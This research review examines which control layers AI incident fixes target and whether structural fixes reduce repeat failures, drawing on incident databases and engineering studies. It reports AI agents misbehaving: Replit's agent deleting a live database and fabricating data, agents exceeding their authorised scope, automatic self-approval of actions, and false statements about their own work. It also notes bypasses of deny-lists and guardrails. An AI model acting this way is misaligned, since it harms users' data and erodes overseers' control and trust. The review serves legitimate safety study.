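# Where AI incident fixes are applied, and whether that predicts repeat failures

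## What a fix can change: five control layers

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, an OECD paper by Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), lists the harms that count: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, such as a near miss or a staged demonstration, is an AI hazard.

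After an incident, the people who build or run the system usually change something to prevent a repeat. They may rewrite the text that steers the model, issue a policy to staff, retrain the model, reduce what the system is able to do, or rebuild part of it. Engineers have strong opinions about which of these work, but there is less evidence. No published study seems to have sorted a large public set of AI incidents by kind of fix and then tracked repeats. The existing evidence is partial and comes from incident databases, engineering records, regulators' files, and some experiments. Comparing these sources requires a common vocabulary.

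Many of the relevant incidents involve AI agents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a large language model combined with other software so that it can call and run external tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can run commands or send mail and then act on the results.

Developers steer both kinds of system partly with a system prompt, a text that the model receives at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* describes one for its Claude models that supplies current information and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises it from time to time, which is much less work than training a new model. Coding agents also read instruction files, which are plain-text rules that a team keeps next to its code. *ContextCov* (2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public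 code repositories that contain one.

Much of what outsiders know about fixes comes from postmortems. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions taken to resolve it, its root causes, and the follow-up actions meant to prevent a recurrence. Only preventive follow-up counts as a fix, or remediation. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017), also about Google, makes the same distinction. It classes restoring lost data as repair and adding an alarm as detection, so neither counts as prevention.

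### One deletion, five fixes

Suppose a software company gives an AI agent access to its database and asks it to delete old test data. The agent finds a table with an ambiguous name, assumes it is test data, and deletes it, but the table held live customer records. (This example is invented, but a coding agent from the company Replit did delete a customer's live database in 2025.) The software company restores the table from a backup. To prevent a repeat, it can change any of five control layers, which are parts of the whole system, including the people in it.

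| Control layer | What belongs to it | Possible fix after the deletion | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance for people | Policies, documentation, disclaimers, training | A rule that staff must not connect the agent to the live database | Text-level |
| Instructions to the model | System prompts, rule files, warnings | A line in the system prompt: never delete customer tables | Text-level |
| Model and filter changes | Retraining, return to an older model, classifiers that screen inputs or outputs | A classifier that screens each command for dangerous deletions | Neither |
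| Permissions | Credentials, scopes, limits, approval steps that software enforces | A database login that cannot delete customer tables | Structural |
| Architecture | Separate environments, isolation, tracking of data flows, removal of a capability | The agent works on a copy, with no connection to the live database | Structural |

Each of these would have to survive something different.

The staff rule works if every engineer has read it and remembers it when connecting the agent, even under a deadline. Lunney and colleagues suggest testing such fixes by asking whether a new hire, or a sleepy engineer at four in the morning, would make the same mistake again.

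The line in the system prompt has to reach the model in every session and still affect its behavior after hours of work. It also has to address the cause of the failure, which it does not do well in this example. The agent thought the table held test data, so it could have been following "never delete customer tables" as it understood the rule and still deleted the table.

A prohibition written into a prompt may lose its effect as a session gets longer. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in a scripted debugging session under eight rules. In one model, Mistral Large 3, compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, while compliance with rules that required it to add something stayed at 100%. This is a concern for incident fixes, which are often prohibitions.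 However, all eight rules concerned formatting, and Gamage has not yet tested whether real security rules fade at the same rate. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost none of the rules at any session length.

*MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a test of coding agents over many turns, found that adherence to rules declined much less when the rules were in a repository's policy file than when users gave them in conversation. Agents also handled changed rules worse than new ones, probably because the old version interfered. Teams that amend a prompt after an incident are often changing an existing rule. Anthropic advises users of its coding agent, Claude Code, to add a line to the instruction file when the model makes the same mistake twice, but warns on the same page that files longer than about 200 lines reduce adherence. If so, a team that adds a line after every incident gradually makes the model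 less reliable at following the existing ones.

The classifier prevents a repeat failure only if it recognises the next dangerous command, which may look unlike the last. Retraining works only if what the model learned carries over to other tables and other wordings, and if a later model update doesn't undo it. The success of either fix is measured by how often it prevents a failure.

The restricted login works however the model interprets the table's name. It fails if the agent can read a file containing a password with broader access, or if someone expands the login's permissions six months later because a job would not run. The separate copy fails if it is no longer isolated from the live system, for instance because an engineer pasted live credentials into the test environment to save time. Someone has to do something to defeat either fix, whereas a policy can fail just because someone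 forgets a rule.

### The coding rule

A fix is text-level if it fails when the model or the person ignores the text, and structural if software or the structure of the system makes it hold anyway. When a company changes both its prompt and its permissions, the combined fix is structural, because a text-level fix consists of text only.

Retraining and classifiers need a separate count from text and structural fixes. They do not rely on text that the model can ignore, but they do not make the bad action impossible either. Including them in either group would credit that group's fixes with whatever retraining and classifiers achieve.

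Vendors make much the same distinction. In its documentation, Anthropic calls instruction files "context, not enforced configuration" and points users to settings and hooks when they want to block an action whatever the model decides. A hook is a command that the software runs at a fixed point in the agent's work. The word "hook" in a postmortem is not enough to classify a fix, because Anthropic also offers hooks in which a model evaluates the condition. A fix that uses one of those is a filter.

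Confirmation steps are the hardest to assign to a layer. The line "Ask the user before deleting anything" in a system prompt is an instruction to the model, while a program that blocks every delete command until somebody clicks a button is a permission. The two can look identical to a user when the model follows the instruction, and a company may describe both as "we added a confirmation step". The labels on a product's settings can also mislead. When Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot in May and June 2026, they set a permission to "Needs approval" and saw the system approve the creation of an email draft by itself, without telling the user. They concluded that a language model was sometimes doing the reviewing, which means the setting worked as a filter for those actions.

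Reviews work the same way. A policy that a second engineer must review each change is guidance for people, while a deployment system that blocks unreviewed changes is a permission. In an example from Google, Lunney and colleagues replace "Make sure engineer checks that database schema can be parsed before updating" with an automated check that runs before the change goes in. An enforced human review is slightly weaker than an automated check, because software can guarantee that the review takes place but not that the reviewer reads anything. It still counts as structural, since nobody can skip it by forgetting.

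A command deny-list, a list of commands that the software refuses to run, is also structural by this rule, but it is often a poor fix. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a standard reference in computer security, argued that access should be based on permission rather than exclusion. An error in a list of permitted actions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while an error in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, reports a test of 1,709 real deny-lists in which more than two thirds proved fragile, even against the kind of bypass that worked least often. Calling a fix "structural" therefore means only that it does not depend on obedience, not that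 it works well.

Withdrawing a feature counts as an architecture fix if the agent can no longer use the capability. If the company hides a button while the agent can still call the function behind it, or tells the model not to offer the function, the fix relies on text. Many withdrawals are temporary, and when the feature returns, the fix to classify is whatever change came with it.

### Where the ranking comes from

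The idea that some layers are better than others comes largely from factories. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US institute for occupational safety research, ranks five ways to protect workers from a hazard: eliminate it, substitute something safer, block it with an engineered barrier, change how people work, and give them protective equipment. The top three are generally more effective because they work "without significant human interaction". Lower-ranked measures such as training, job rotation and respirators require continuing effort from workers and supervisors. Hospitals rank their corrective actions similarly.

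Most of this carries over to software. Removing the agent's connection to the live database is elimination, a restricted login is an engineered barrier, and a staff policy is an administrative control. Instructions to the model have no industrial counterpart, because a machine such as a lathe can't read safety instructions. Classing them with the staff policy assumes that models follow instructions roughly as unreliably as tired people do. That analogy could turn out wrong as models improve.

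Computer security has a similar principle called least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles. Every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle is useful even when there is no attacker. The agent in the example needed permission to delete test tables, but not customer records. With a narrower login, its misreading would have produced an error message.

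The right rank for model changes is less clear. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) starts from an international safety standard with three steps (inherently safe design, then guards, then information for users) and arranges AI safeguards from the data and the model outward to the system and its surroundings. This order seems to place retraining ahead of permissions. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) doesn't settle the ranking because it gives model alignment and content controls categories of their own, which is another reason to keep the model layer out of the comparison.

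### The hypothesis and the case against it

The same failure should therefore return less often after a structural fix than after a text-level fix, given the same amount of use. People who write about agents tend to assume this. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes permission gates and similar devices as moving control "from fragile text prompts to enforceable interfaces". That may well be right, but it is a claim about design and isn't based on counts of repeated incidents. There are decent reasons to doubt that the difference is large or that it appears everywhere.

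Structural fixes make an agent less useful. A login that cannot delete anything would have saved the customer table, but it would also have made the agent useless for clearing out test data. Somebody will then want the old login back. Rashidi describes a study of 290 public misuse reports across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely had to choose between unrestricted access to files and constant requests for approval. Michael and Roesner point out that people who face too many such requests tend to grant too much, and an approval step is then not much stronger than a written warning. NIOSH also says that elimination and substitution are easiest at the design stage and can be the hardest measures to fit into an existing process, which is where a fix after an incident always has to go.

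People also misconfigure enforcement mechanisms. Every mechanism in Rashidi's review depends on a sound policy, and none deals with mistakes in writing one. The enforcement software can also have faults. Early versions of Claude Code could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the required dialog.

Probably the strongest objection is that a permission can fail to address the cause of a failure at all. Permissions determine which actions an agent may take, and many failures consist of a permitted action that nobody wanted. Rashidi reports an experiment with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs that counted how often coding agents did more than the user had requested. Removing one sentence stating the authorised scope from the prompt raised the rate for Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. Every extra action was within the agent's permissions, so the sentence had been preventing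 actions that the access rules allowed.

Some rules are hard to turn into software checks. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the instruction files of 64 popular projects and found 1,361 statements that required, forbade or conditioned an action. Software could in principle observe compliance with 1,127 of them, but only 26.4% of those were complete enough to become a fixed check. The others depended on knowing the project or the current task (for example, "Do not update dependencies without approval"). The share that can become checks is probably higher after an incident, because many of the statements are coding conventions with no bearing on safety, and a company that has just lost a table knows which table to protect. The risk is that the fix will protect only that table. Lunney and colleagues cite a colleague at Google who said they rarely repeated incidents but sometimes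 had similar ones.

Checks at the wrong level also miss things. Software that inspects an agent's tool calls will not detect a forbidden command inside a script that the agent wrote earlier and now runs. Zheng and colleagues therefore built a system that enforces rules in the core of the operating system, where such indirect routes are visible. In a benchmark of 361 personal-assistant tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that designers who concentrate on such mechanisms, especially those that are logically impossible to defeat, may come to feel false confidence in the system as a whole.

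## Fixes counted in public incident databases

Counting fixes requires a list of incidents, and four public databases provide one: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the Agent Incident Registry. Their main purpose is to document harm, so a record includes what a company changed afterwards only if one of its sources reported it.

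Three studies have counted responses to incidents in public databases. The share of cases that led to some kind of response ranged from 0.5% to 71%, almost entirely because the studies counted different things. None of them sorted fixes by control layer.

### How cases get into the databases

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database and modelled it on the shared accident records that helped make commercial aviation safer. Specialist investigators write the aviation records, but the AI Incident Database relies on news articles. Anyone can submit an article through a web form, and editors review submissions and group articles about the same event into one incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed a March 2025 copy of the database, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 articles, almost all in English.

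A handful of people, including current and former editors, had each submitted hundreds of those articles. One of them told Richards and colleagues that they stop looking for coverage of an incident when new articles add nothing interesting or when they run out of time. A fix that a company announces in a release note two months later is therefore unlikely to be recorded.

The AIAAIC Repository also depends on volunteers, who compile entries by hand from public sources. The OECD's monitoring software automatically collects news from around the world in near real time and clusters articles about the same event.

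The Agent Incident Registry is the newest and narrowest of the four databases. It covers AI agents and some autonomous machines, such as self-driving cars. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, researchers' write-ups, court records and the press. The curators found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records as of September 5, 2026. Each record has a source that the curators retrieved and a quoted sentence from it.

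The databases define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes near misses and allegations, AIAAIC includes controversies, and the OECD includes hazards. The Registry includes demonstrations but labels them separately. Of its 487 records, 285 are vulnerabilities that somebody reported to a vendor or attacks that researchers staged, and only five of those 285 hurt anyone. Of all 487 records, 184 involve real harm.

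The 92 records with no attacker are probably the most useful for studying fixes, because they cover incidents such as a helpful agent deleting a live database. In 87 of them, someone suffered real harm. If a researcher knew the fix for all 87 and the fixes were spread evenly across the five control layers, each layer would have about 17 cases, and only some of those would have had a chance to fail again.

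Selection bias affects all four. Richards and colleagues point out that news coverage favours surprising or controversial events and misses harms that nobody has investigated. They found seven incidents involving ShotSpotter, a product that police use to locate gunfire, and suspect that its prominence partly reflects the interests of a few editors. In the Registry, one security researcher's website is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts depend on who publishes. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could affect what they collect and how they code it.

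### Where a record could mention a fix

| Database | Who selects cases | Where a fix could appear |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The public and editors, from news articles | Articles that editors tag as official responses |
| AIAAIC Repository | Volunteers, from public sources | Summaries and a category for responses |
| OECD monitor | Software, from news articles | Summaries, and possibly a field for mitigation |
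| Agent Incident Registry | Curators, from 17 kinds of source | A field for remediation |

Three of these databases include the deletion of a customer's live database by Replit's coding agent, so it is a fair example of a record. The AI Incident Database lists it as incident 1152, with five articles, the companies and people involved, and a link through which anyone can add a response. Editors can also attach standard labels to an incident. One set, from MIT, identifies who caused a risk and whether they intended to, and others classify the harm or the technical failure. None of the sets has a label for fixes.

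The AI-written summary that opens the OECD's version, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), mentions the ignored instructions, the deleted database and the fabricated data, but no change that Replit made afterwards. Published descriptions of the OECD's monitor differ on whether it records such changes. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) lists mitigation actions among the details it records, while Kumar and colleagues list only harm, severity, geography and the people affected.

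The Agent Incident Registry is the only one of the four databases with a field plainly meant for remediation. Kumar and colleagues describe the record format as also having a field for the guardrail (the safeguard in place at the time) and another for whether something got past it. They do not report how many records have the remediation field filled in. Remediation is also missing from the Registry's list of details coded on every record, and from the similar list for new cases in *Submit an incident*.

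Nobody seems to have coded the remediation field either. The curators sorted their free-text guardrail descriptions into eleven kinds but describe no such sorting for remediation, so anyone who wanted to know the control layer of each fix would have to read the entries one by one. The Agent Incident Registry promises open exports of the whole dataset, but its terms require permission from its owner, Enkrypt AI, to reuse the data. It is unclear whether the exports include remediation.

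The neighbouring fields suggest that data on where fixes were applied would be patchy. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show whether a safeguard held. The field for the tools an agent had access to is "unknown" in all 487, so a researcher cannot tell whether a fix narrowed the agent's permissions.

Kumar and colleagues exclude control outcomes from their statistics and rule out using the Registry to estimate how well controls work, because data is missing and controls that hold are seldom reported. For example, if a company responds to a deletion by only rewriting its agent's prompt, and the agent deletes another table, there may be a headline, whereas a restricted login that blocked the second deletion would leave no event to disclose. Security researchers also like to publish ways around enforced controls, which could bias the data in the opposite direction, and a database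 of failures cannot show which effect is larger.

### Official responses are almost absent

In 2023 the AI Incident Database's editors began to tag official responses, which they define as public responses from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for building or running the system. A good response would explain what happened, why, and what the company is doing to prevent a repeat.

By March 2025, editors had put the tag on 163 articles about 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues read all 638 articles about those incidents and concluded that 97% of the tagged ones did not meet the definition. Many of these recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Others quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame somebody else. For instance, when journalists accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing articles by invented authors, its publisher blamed the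 outside firm that had supplied the articles.

Five articles were proper official responses, including a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and a Google statement about historically inaccurate images from Gemini. The companies said they intended to learn and improve but did not say what they would do differently, so even these five cannot be used to classify fixes. (One passage in the study gives the total as 64 rather than 163, but only 163 fits the 97%.)

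One other tagged article reports that the Detroit police changed how they use facial recognition after three false arrests and a lawsuit. Under the coding rule for control layers, this change would count as guidance for people unless software enforces the new procedure.

The tags are also unevenly distributed. Incidents with no known developer or operator make up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a tagged response. Four fifths of the incidents in that group involve deepfakes, and the "response" is often a campaign for a new law. Incidents in which one company both built and ran the system make up 45% of the database but only 33% of those with a tagged response. Fixes would be easiest to identify in these cases, because a single company could both make and describe them.

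A company's response may also depend on who was harmed. Richards and colleagues contrast Tay, which harmed users and led to a blog post, with a later incident in which Microsoft harmed an organisation and opened an official investigation within a month. They call this evidence tentative, and two cases can't establish much. If the pattern is real, it would distort any comparison of fixes, because incidents with the best-documented remedies would differ from the rest in who complained.

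### What followed 1,060 incidents

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) made a much larger attempt in *What Comes After Harm?*. They were interested in justice for the people harmed, and treated everything that followed an incident as relevant, including lawsuits and protests. They took all 1,060 complete AIAAIC entries from before December 2024, developed ten categories of action from a sample of 200, and used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to apply the categories to the whole set. An incident could fall under several categories.

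The last column below compares those categories with the five control layers.

| What followed | Incidents | Share | Control layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the responsible party | 541 | 51.0% | None |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% | None |
| Start of legal action | 176 | 16.6% | None |
| Removal of content, or product recall | 121 | 11.4% | Usually none; depends on the recall |
| Fines, charges, bans, dismissals | 114 | 10.8% | Usually none; a ban can remove the system |
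| Change to AI design or development | 112 | 10.6% | Could be any layer |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% | None |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7.5% | Guidance for people, if the policy is internal |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% | None |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4.4% | Architecture |

The companies behind AI systems made statements after 489 incidents and changed a design after 109. Xiao and colleagues conclude that companies are more likely to manage perceptions than to correct anything. That may be true, but the data can't fully support it, because news articles quote statements and companies don't have to tell journalists when they change a system. The researchers acknowledge that undisclosed internal changes would lead them to underestimate remedies.

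Xiao and colleagues report that 28% of incidents led to "reform", their word for changes meant to prevent future harm. Their text and summary table are inconsistent about whether removing content counts as reform, but the 28% figure must include removals. Design changes, discontinued products and changes of law or policy add up to only 238 incidents, or 22%, even if no incident involved more than one of them. Removing an offensive image is closer to cleanup than to a fix, because the system can produce another one.

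A stricter count includes only recognisable fixes by AI companies, which made design changes after 109 incidents, discontinued something after 39 and changed a policy after 29. If these never overlapped, they cover 177 incidents, or 17%. Some of the companies' 97 removals and recalls also belong in the total. For example, Tesla recalled about 50,000 cars and withdrew their "Assertive" driving mode, which is an architecture fix because it removed a capability. So perhaps a fifth of AIAAIC incidents have a fix on public record, though the share could be much lower or higher.

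Dividing that fifth into layers is harder, because the categories group actions by purpose rather than mechanism. The 112 design changes include a model change, LinkedIn's revision of an algorithm that guessed names in a biased way, but the same category could also include a new approval step or a rewritten system prompt. One clear permissions change is in the policy category. After a defamatory video, the company Synthesia restricted some kinds of content to verified business customers. Its software may well enforce that limit, but Xiao and colleagues grouped it with new laws and updated privacy policies.

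The labels also contain errors. To test the model, three people coded 200 incidents, 20 for each category, and the model's labels matched theirs on 87% of actions. That is decent for a broad picture but not very good for a rare category. If the model wrongly labeled 5% of the incidents without a design change as having one, that would add about 47 false cases to a category with 112. The real error rate for that category could be lower or higher.

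The 112 incidents are few enough to read by hand. A reader could start the missing count, at least for fixes reported in the press, by returning to the articles and assigning each change to a control layer. Xiao and colleagues had no reason to do this, and they did not track what happened after each incident. They mention that companies do not have to explain a withdrawal or keep it in place, and that similar features sometimes return in modified form.

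### Nearly 24,000 labels

Popchanovska and colleagues made the largest count, which covers 9,705 articles from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. They used GPT-5-mini to extract every action that an article described as a response. The model extracted at least one action from 6,893 of the articles (71%).

This is far above the roughly 17% in the AIAAIC data because almost anything counts as mitigation. In the paper's example, the model extracted nine actions from an article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app. One of them, a machine-learning system to find harmful videos, is clearly a fix at the model and filter layer. Another, age limits on some videos, would count as permissions if the app enforces them. The other seven are clean-up, statements, or work that depends on people. They include an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels, a remark that YouTube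 acts quickly when it finds bad content, and a promise that thousands of people would be working to flag it.

The extraction prompt also raises doubt, because it restricted the model to what the article stated but included a rule for suggesting future preventive actions. Popchanovska and colleagues do not explain how they separated these suggestions from actions people had taken.

The classification of actions started from the taxonomy in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, a paper by researchers connected with MIT. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* collected 831 measures from 13 existing frameworks and grouped them into 23 subcategories under four headings: governance, technical controls, operational processes and transparency. The taxonomy therefore reflects what experts recommend before anything goes wrong. It has no categories for a company shutting off its product, paying a victim, being sued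 or issuing a denial.

Popchanovska and colleagues added nine subcategories for such cases, for a total of 32. GPT-5-mini then assigned up to five of them to each article, producing 23,994 labels, or about 3.5 per article. The researchers checked 300 randomly chosen articles by hand and revised the prompt until they were satisfied. They defined accuracy as their own agreement on whether a label fitted, but give no accuracy figure. Different prompts changed the share of each category by only 1% to 3%, which shows consistency but not accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake under every prompt.

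Their best-known number, a "67%" expansion of the taxonomy, is the ratio of the 9,629 labels given to the nine new subcategories to the 14,365 given to the 23 old ones. The new subcategories make up 40% of all labels, and adding them raised the number of subcategories by 39%. These figures measure how poorly a taxonomy built from recommendations fitted the responses that newspapers report, not how often incidents are fixed.

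### Sorting the labels into control layers

The table below sorts all 32 subcategories into the five layers, using the published definitions for the nine new subcategories and the names of the older ones.

| Control layer | Subcategories | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for people | Safety frameworks; system documentation; risk disclosure; training and supportive measures | The last includes counselling for victims |
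| Instructions to the model | None | A rewritten prompt has no label |
| Model and filter changes | Model alignment; content controls | Prompt changes may be hidden in either |
| Permissions | Access management; usage and access limitations | The second includes pausing a launch in one country |
| Architecture | System and feature restrictions | Includes promises not to use AI for some tasks |
| Several possible | Model security; safety engineering; data governance; staged deployment | The name does not determine the layer |
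| None | The other 19, such as audits, monitoring, court action, compensation and denial | They do not directly change the system |

Only nine of the 32 subcategories belong mainly to one layer, and even those include fixes from other layers. For example, "System and feature restrictions" looks like the best measure of architecture fixes, but its definition also covers blocking certain kinds of questions, which a filter might do, and a company's promise not to use AI in some way, which is a policy.

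The paper's text does not include the counts needed to complete this table. Popchanovska and colleagues show the number of labels in each subcategory in a bar chart, without listing the figures, and say the data is in a GitHub repository. The text gives only the totals for new labels (9,629) and old labels (14,365). These totals cannot be used to estimate how often companies choose each layer, because the split between new and old does not follow the layers. Permissions, for example, have one subcategory in each group.

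### Why complete counts would still fall short

Exact figures for every subcategory would be interesting, but they would not reveal how often companies choose each kind of fix.

One reason is that fixes are counted per article. The AI Incident Database averages about five articles per incident, with a range of 1 to 58, and the 48 incidents with a tagged response average about 13. The same fix can therefore be counted a dozen times if the incident provokes a public reaction, but only once if a single trade publication mentioned it. Some events, such as the Replit deletion, also appear in more than one of the three databases, and Popchanovska and colleagues do not describe merging articles about the same event.

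The labels also combine actions by different people and organizations. A judge who fines a lawyer for citing invented cases, a regulator that opens an inquiry and a company that withdraws a feature all count as "mitigating" the incident, though only the company has changed the system. Separating these actions would require a record of who acted, which Xiao and colleagues kept but Popchanovska and colleagues did not report.

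The databases have no label for prompt changes, which is probably the most serious problem in using them to test whether structural fixes work better. They can measure only one of the two text-level layers, guidance for people. If a company responds to an incident by adding a sentence to its system prompt, the fix might be recorded under model alignment, under content controls, or not at all. Prompt changes are quick and easy to make, so they may well be the most common fix for chatbots and agents, but these databases cannot show whether they are.

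The fix a coder records can also depend on when the source was written. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds, the airline promised to update the system, according to Xiao and colleagues. Popchanovska and colleagues report that it suspended the chatbot completely. Both accounts can be true, since a company may promise one thing and later do another. But a coder would record an unspecified update from an early article and the removal of a capability from a later one. Because these are different layers, a study of repeat failures would need to know which fix was in force and when.

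None of the three studies linked a fix to later failures of the same system. Researchers would need to know when each change was made and how much people used the system afterwards. Kumar and colleagues state that public disclosures cannot supply this information. Usage matters because a chatbot that was shut down after an incident will have no repeat failures, and one that was given a new prompt may have none simply because hardly anyone uses it.

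More detail would have to come from the companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which is not enough to understand what agents did. In August 2026, technology companies proposed a scheme called SAFE that would collect some of the missing information (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026). Members would preserve the prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials from an incident, file a confidential report within four business days, and provide an update on remediation within 90 days.

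A coder would need the prompts and permissions to assign a fix to a layer. The proposal covers only some incidents, mainly those in which an AI system gets into somebody else's systems or leaks confidential information, so it might not cover an agent that deletes its own user's data. A 90-day update could describe a fix, but it would often come too early to show whether the failure returned.

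## Fixes in engineering records: cloud incidents, issue trackers and internal postmortems

When an online service fails, its engineers open a ticket and record what they change. These records describe fixes much more precisely than news articles do, and several research teams have classified them. But the results don't show how often organisations choose each control layer after an AI incident. Most of the studies describe how engineers got a service running again or where developers thought a fault lay, and the only study that tracks repeat failures covers a single person's system.

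### How Microsoft restored its AI services

Microsoft keeps an internal database of failures in its cloud services, with notes from on-call engineers on causes and remedies. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used it in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* to study services such as Azure OpenAI, which sells access to GPT models, from June 2020 to February 2024. They classified only high-severity incidents with a detailed root cause, and company policy kept them from publishing the number. Two of them labelled the incidents by hand and agreed closely on how engineers had ended each one, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

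The last column below compares their categories with the five control layers.

| How the incident ended | Share | Example | Control layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-hoc fix | 22.4% | Block a user who had bypassed a size limit, then enforce the limit | Varies; here permissions |
| Self-recovery | 19.7% | An automatic retry succeeds | None |
| Rollback | 15.2% | Return to an earlier version of the software that runs the model | Usually none |
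| Configuration fix | 13.0% | Disable a failing feature, or raise a time limit | Architecture if a capability goes; otherwise none |
| Infrastructure fix | 12.1% | Add machines, restart a component | None |
| External fix | 10.0% | Advise a customer to rewrite a prompt or use a more stable model | Instructions to the model, or the model itself |
| Code fix | 7.6% | Strip invisible characters that could carry hidden commands | Varies; here an input filter |

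These steps ended the disruption for customers, but many do little to stop it happening again. A rollback removes a faulty update, but the same fault can return with the next release unless somebody repairs it. Moving traffic to a healthy data centre does not repair the unhealthy one. About a fifth of the incidents ended without anyone changing anything.

Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but code changes ended only 7.6%. Even if every code change repaired a code bug, engineers ended about two thirds of the code-bug incidents in some other way. Chen, Yan and colleagues attribute this to deadlines, because a rollback is faster than designing, testing and releasing a code change. Microsoft probably repaired many of those bugs later. The shares for each type of fix cover how engineers restored service and exclude what they did to prevent repeats, so they don't show that engineers preferred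 quick fixes to lasting ones.

Most of the failures are also unlike the AI incidents in the public databases. About half made a service slow or unavailable, and more than a third were failed deployments. In 14.5%, the service returned bad output, such as gibberish from faulty processors or harmful text that content filters let through. The only prompt changes the researchers describe are ones that engineers recommended to customers. If Microsoft edited its own system prompts after an incident, those edits are probably in the ad-hoc or configuration categories.

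### What would have prevented a failure

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) classifies 62 incidents involving AI agents by what would have prevented them. Of these, 35 came from the AI Incident Database and nearly all the others from vendors' postmortems and researchers' disclosures. The paper reports that 82% of the incidents involved more than one of the framework's four layers.

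Their layers are scales of agency: a single agent, a group of interacting agents, a team of people and agents, and the whole fleet that a company operates. So this does not show that a fix has to cover several control layers. Measures that count as permissions appear in three of the four layers: narrow credentials under the single agent, approval steps under the team of people and agents, and automatic checks before release under the fleet. The single-agent layer also contains guardrails that screen what an agent does, so its total does not measure permissions alone.

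The coding rule is also hypothetical, because it assigns each incident to the earliest layer that would have interrupted the failure if it had worked correctly. At the invented company whose agent deleted a table of customer records, a narrower login would have stopped the deletion. The incident therefore belongs to the single-agent layer, whether the company then narrowed the login, added a sentence to the prompt or did nothing. Telukunta and colleagues put 52 of the 62 incidents in this layer and acknowledge that their rule pushes incidents towards it. The coding is useful for deciding what to build, but it doesn't show what companies changed or whether the failure came back.

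The coding behind the 82% is also shaky. Language models extracted the features of each incident, fixed rules turned those into layers, and the first author settled disagreements. When the researchers compared models from two companies, agreement on which incidents to include and on the main layer was moderate (kappa 0.64). For the additional layers, the average overlap was only 0.17, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. An incident counts towards the 82% only if it has an additional layer. Two coders can both find several layers while naming different ones, so the 82% might hold if the incidents were recoded, but the coding can't support claims about which layers fail together.

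### Where developers direct fixes for agent bugs

Public issue trackers, where users report bugs and developers discuss them, give more direct evidence of how problems are fixed, because the fix is often a visible change to the code. *SelfHeal* (Islam, Raza and Wardat, 2026) covers 930 bugs in software built around language-model agents. Most came from the question site Stack Overflow, and the rest from GitHub and the forums of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Two doctoral students sorted the fixes into 23 patterns with near-perfect agreement. Only 5% to 7% of the fixes changed a prompt.

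Most of these bugs have little to do with a model's decisions, which may explain why the figure is so low even if prompt edits are the usual response to agent failures. On Stack Overflow, crashes outnumbered wrong outputs by more than ten to one, and typical repairs added a missing processing step or changed the version of a library. Where a post had no verified answer, Islam and colleagues looked for a solution elsewhere, so some of the fixes they recorded should work, but the person who reported the bug may never have applied them.

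Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied a more relevant group of bugs, which appear only when a model responds in a particular way and the surrounding software handles the response badly. This software, called the harness, builds the prompts, interprets the model's output and runs the tools. The researchers started from 32,373 reports about two coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) and two toolkits for building agents (LangChain and CrewAI). They identified 255 such bugs, and two of the researchers classified what the developers did about each one.

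| What the model did | Bugs | Harness changed | Attributed to the model | Unclear | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored task instructions | 67 | 11 | 22 | 24 | 10 |
| Gave a tool unexpected values | 62 | 22 | 5 | 28 | 7 |
| Used the wrong output format | 49 | 18 | 5 | 17 | 9 |
| Made false statements about its work or surroundings | 20 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| Other | 57 | 10 | 2 | 36 | 9 |
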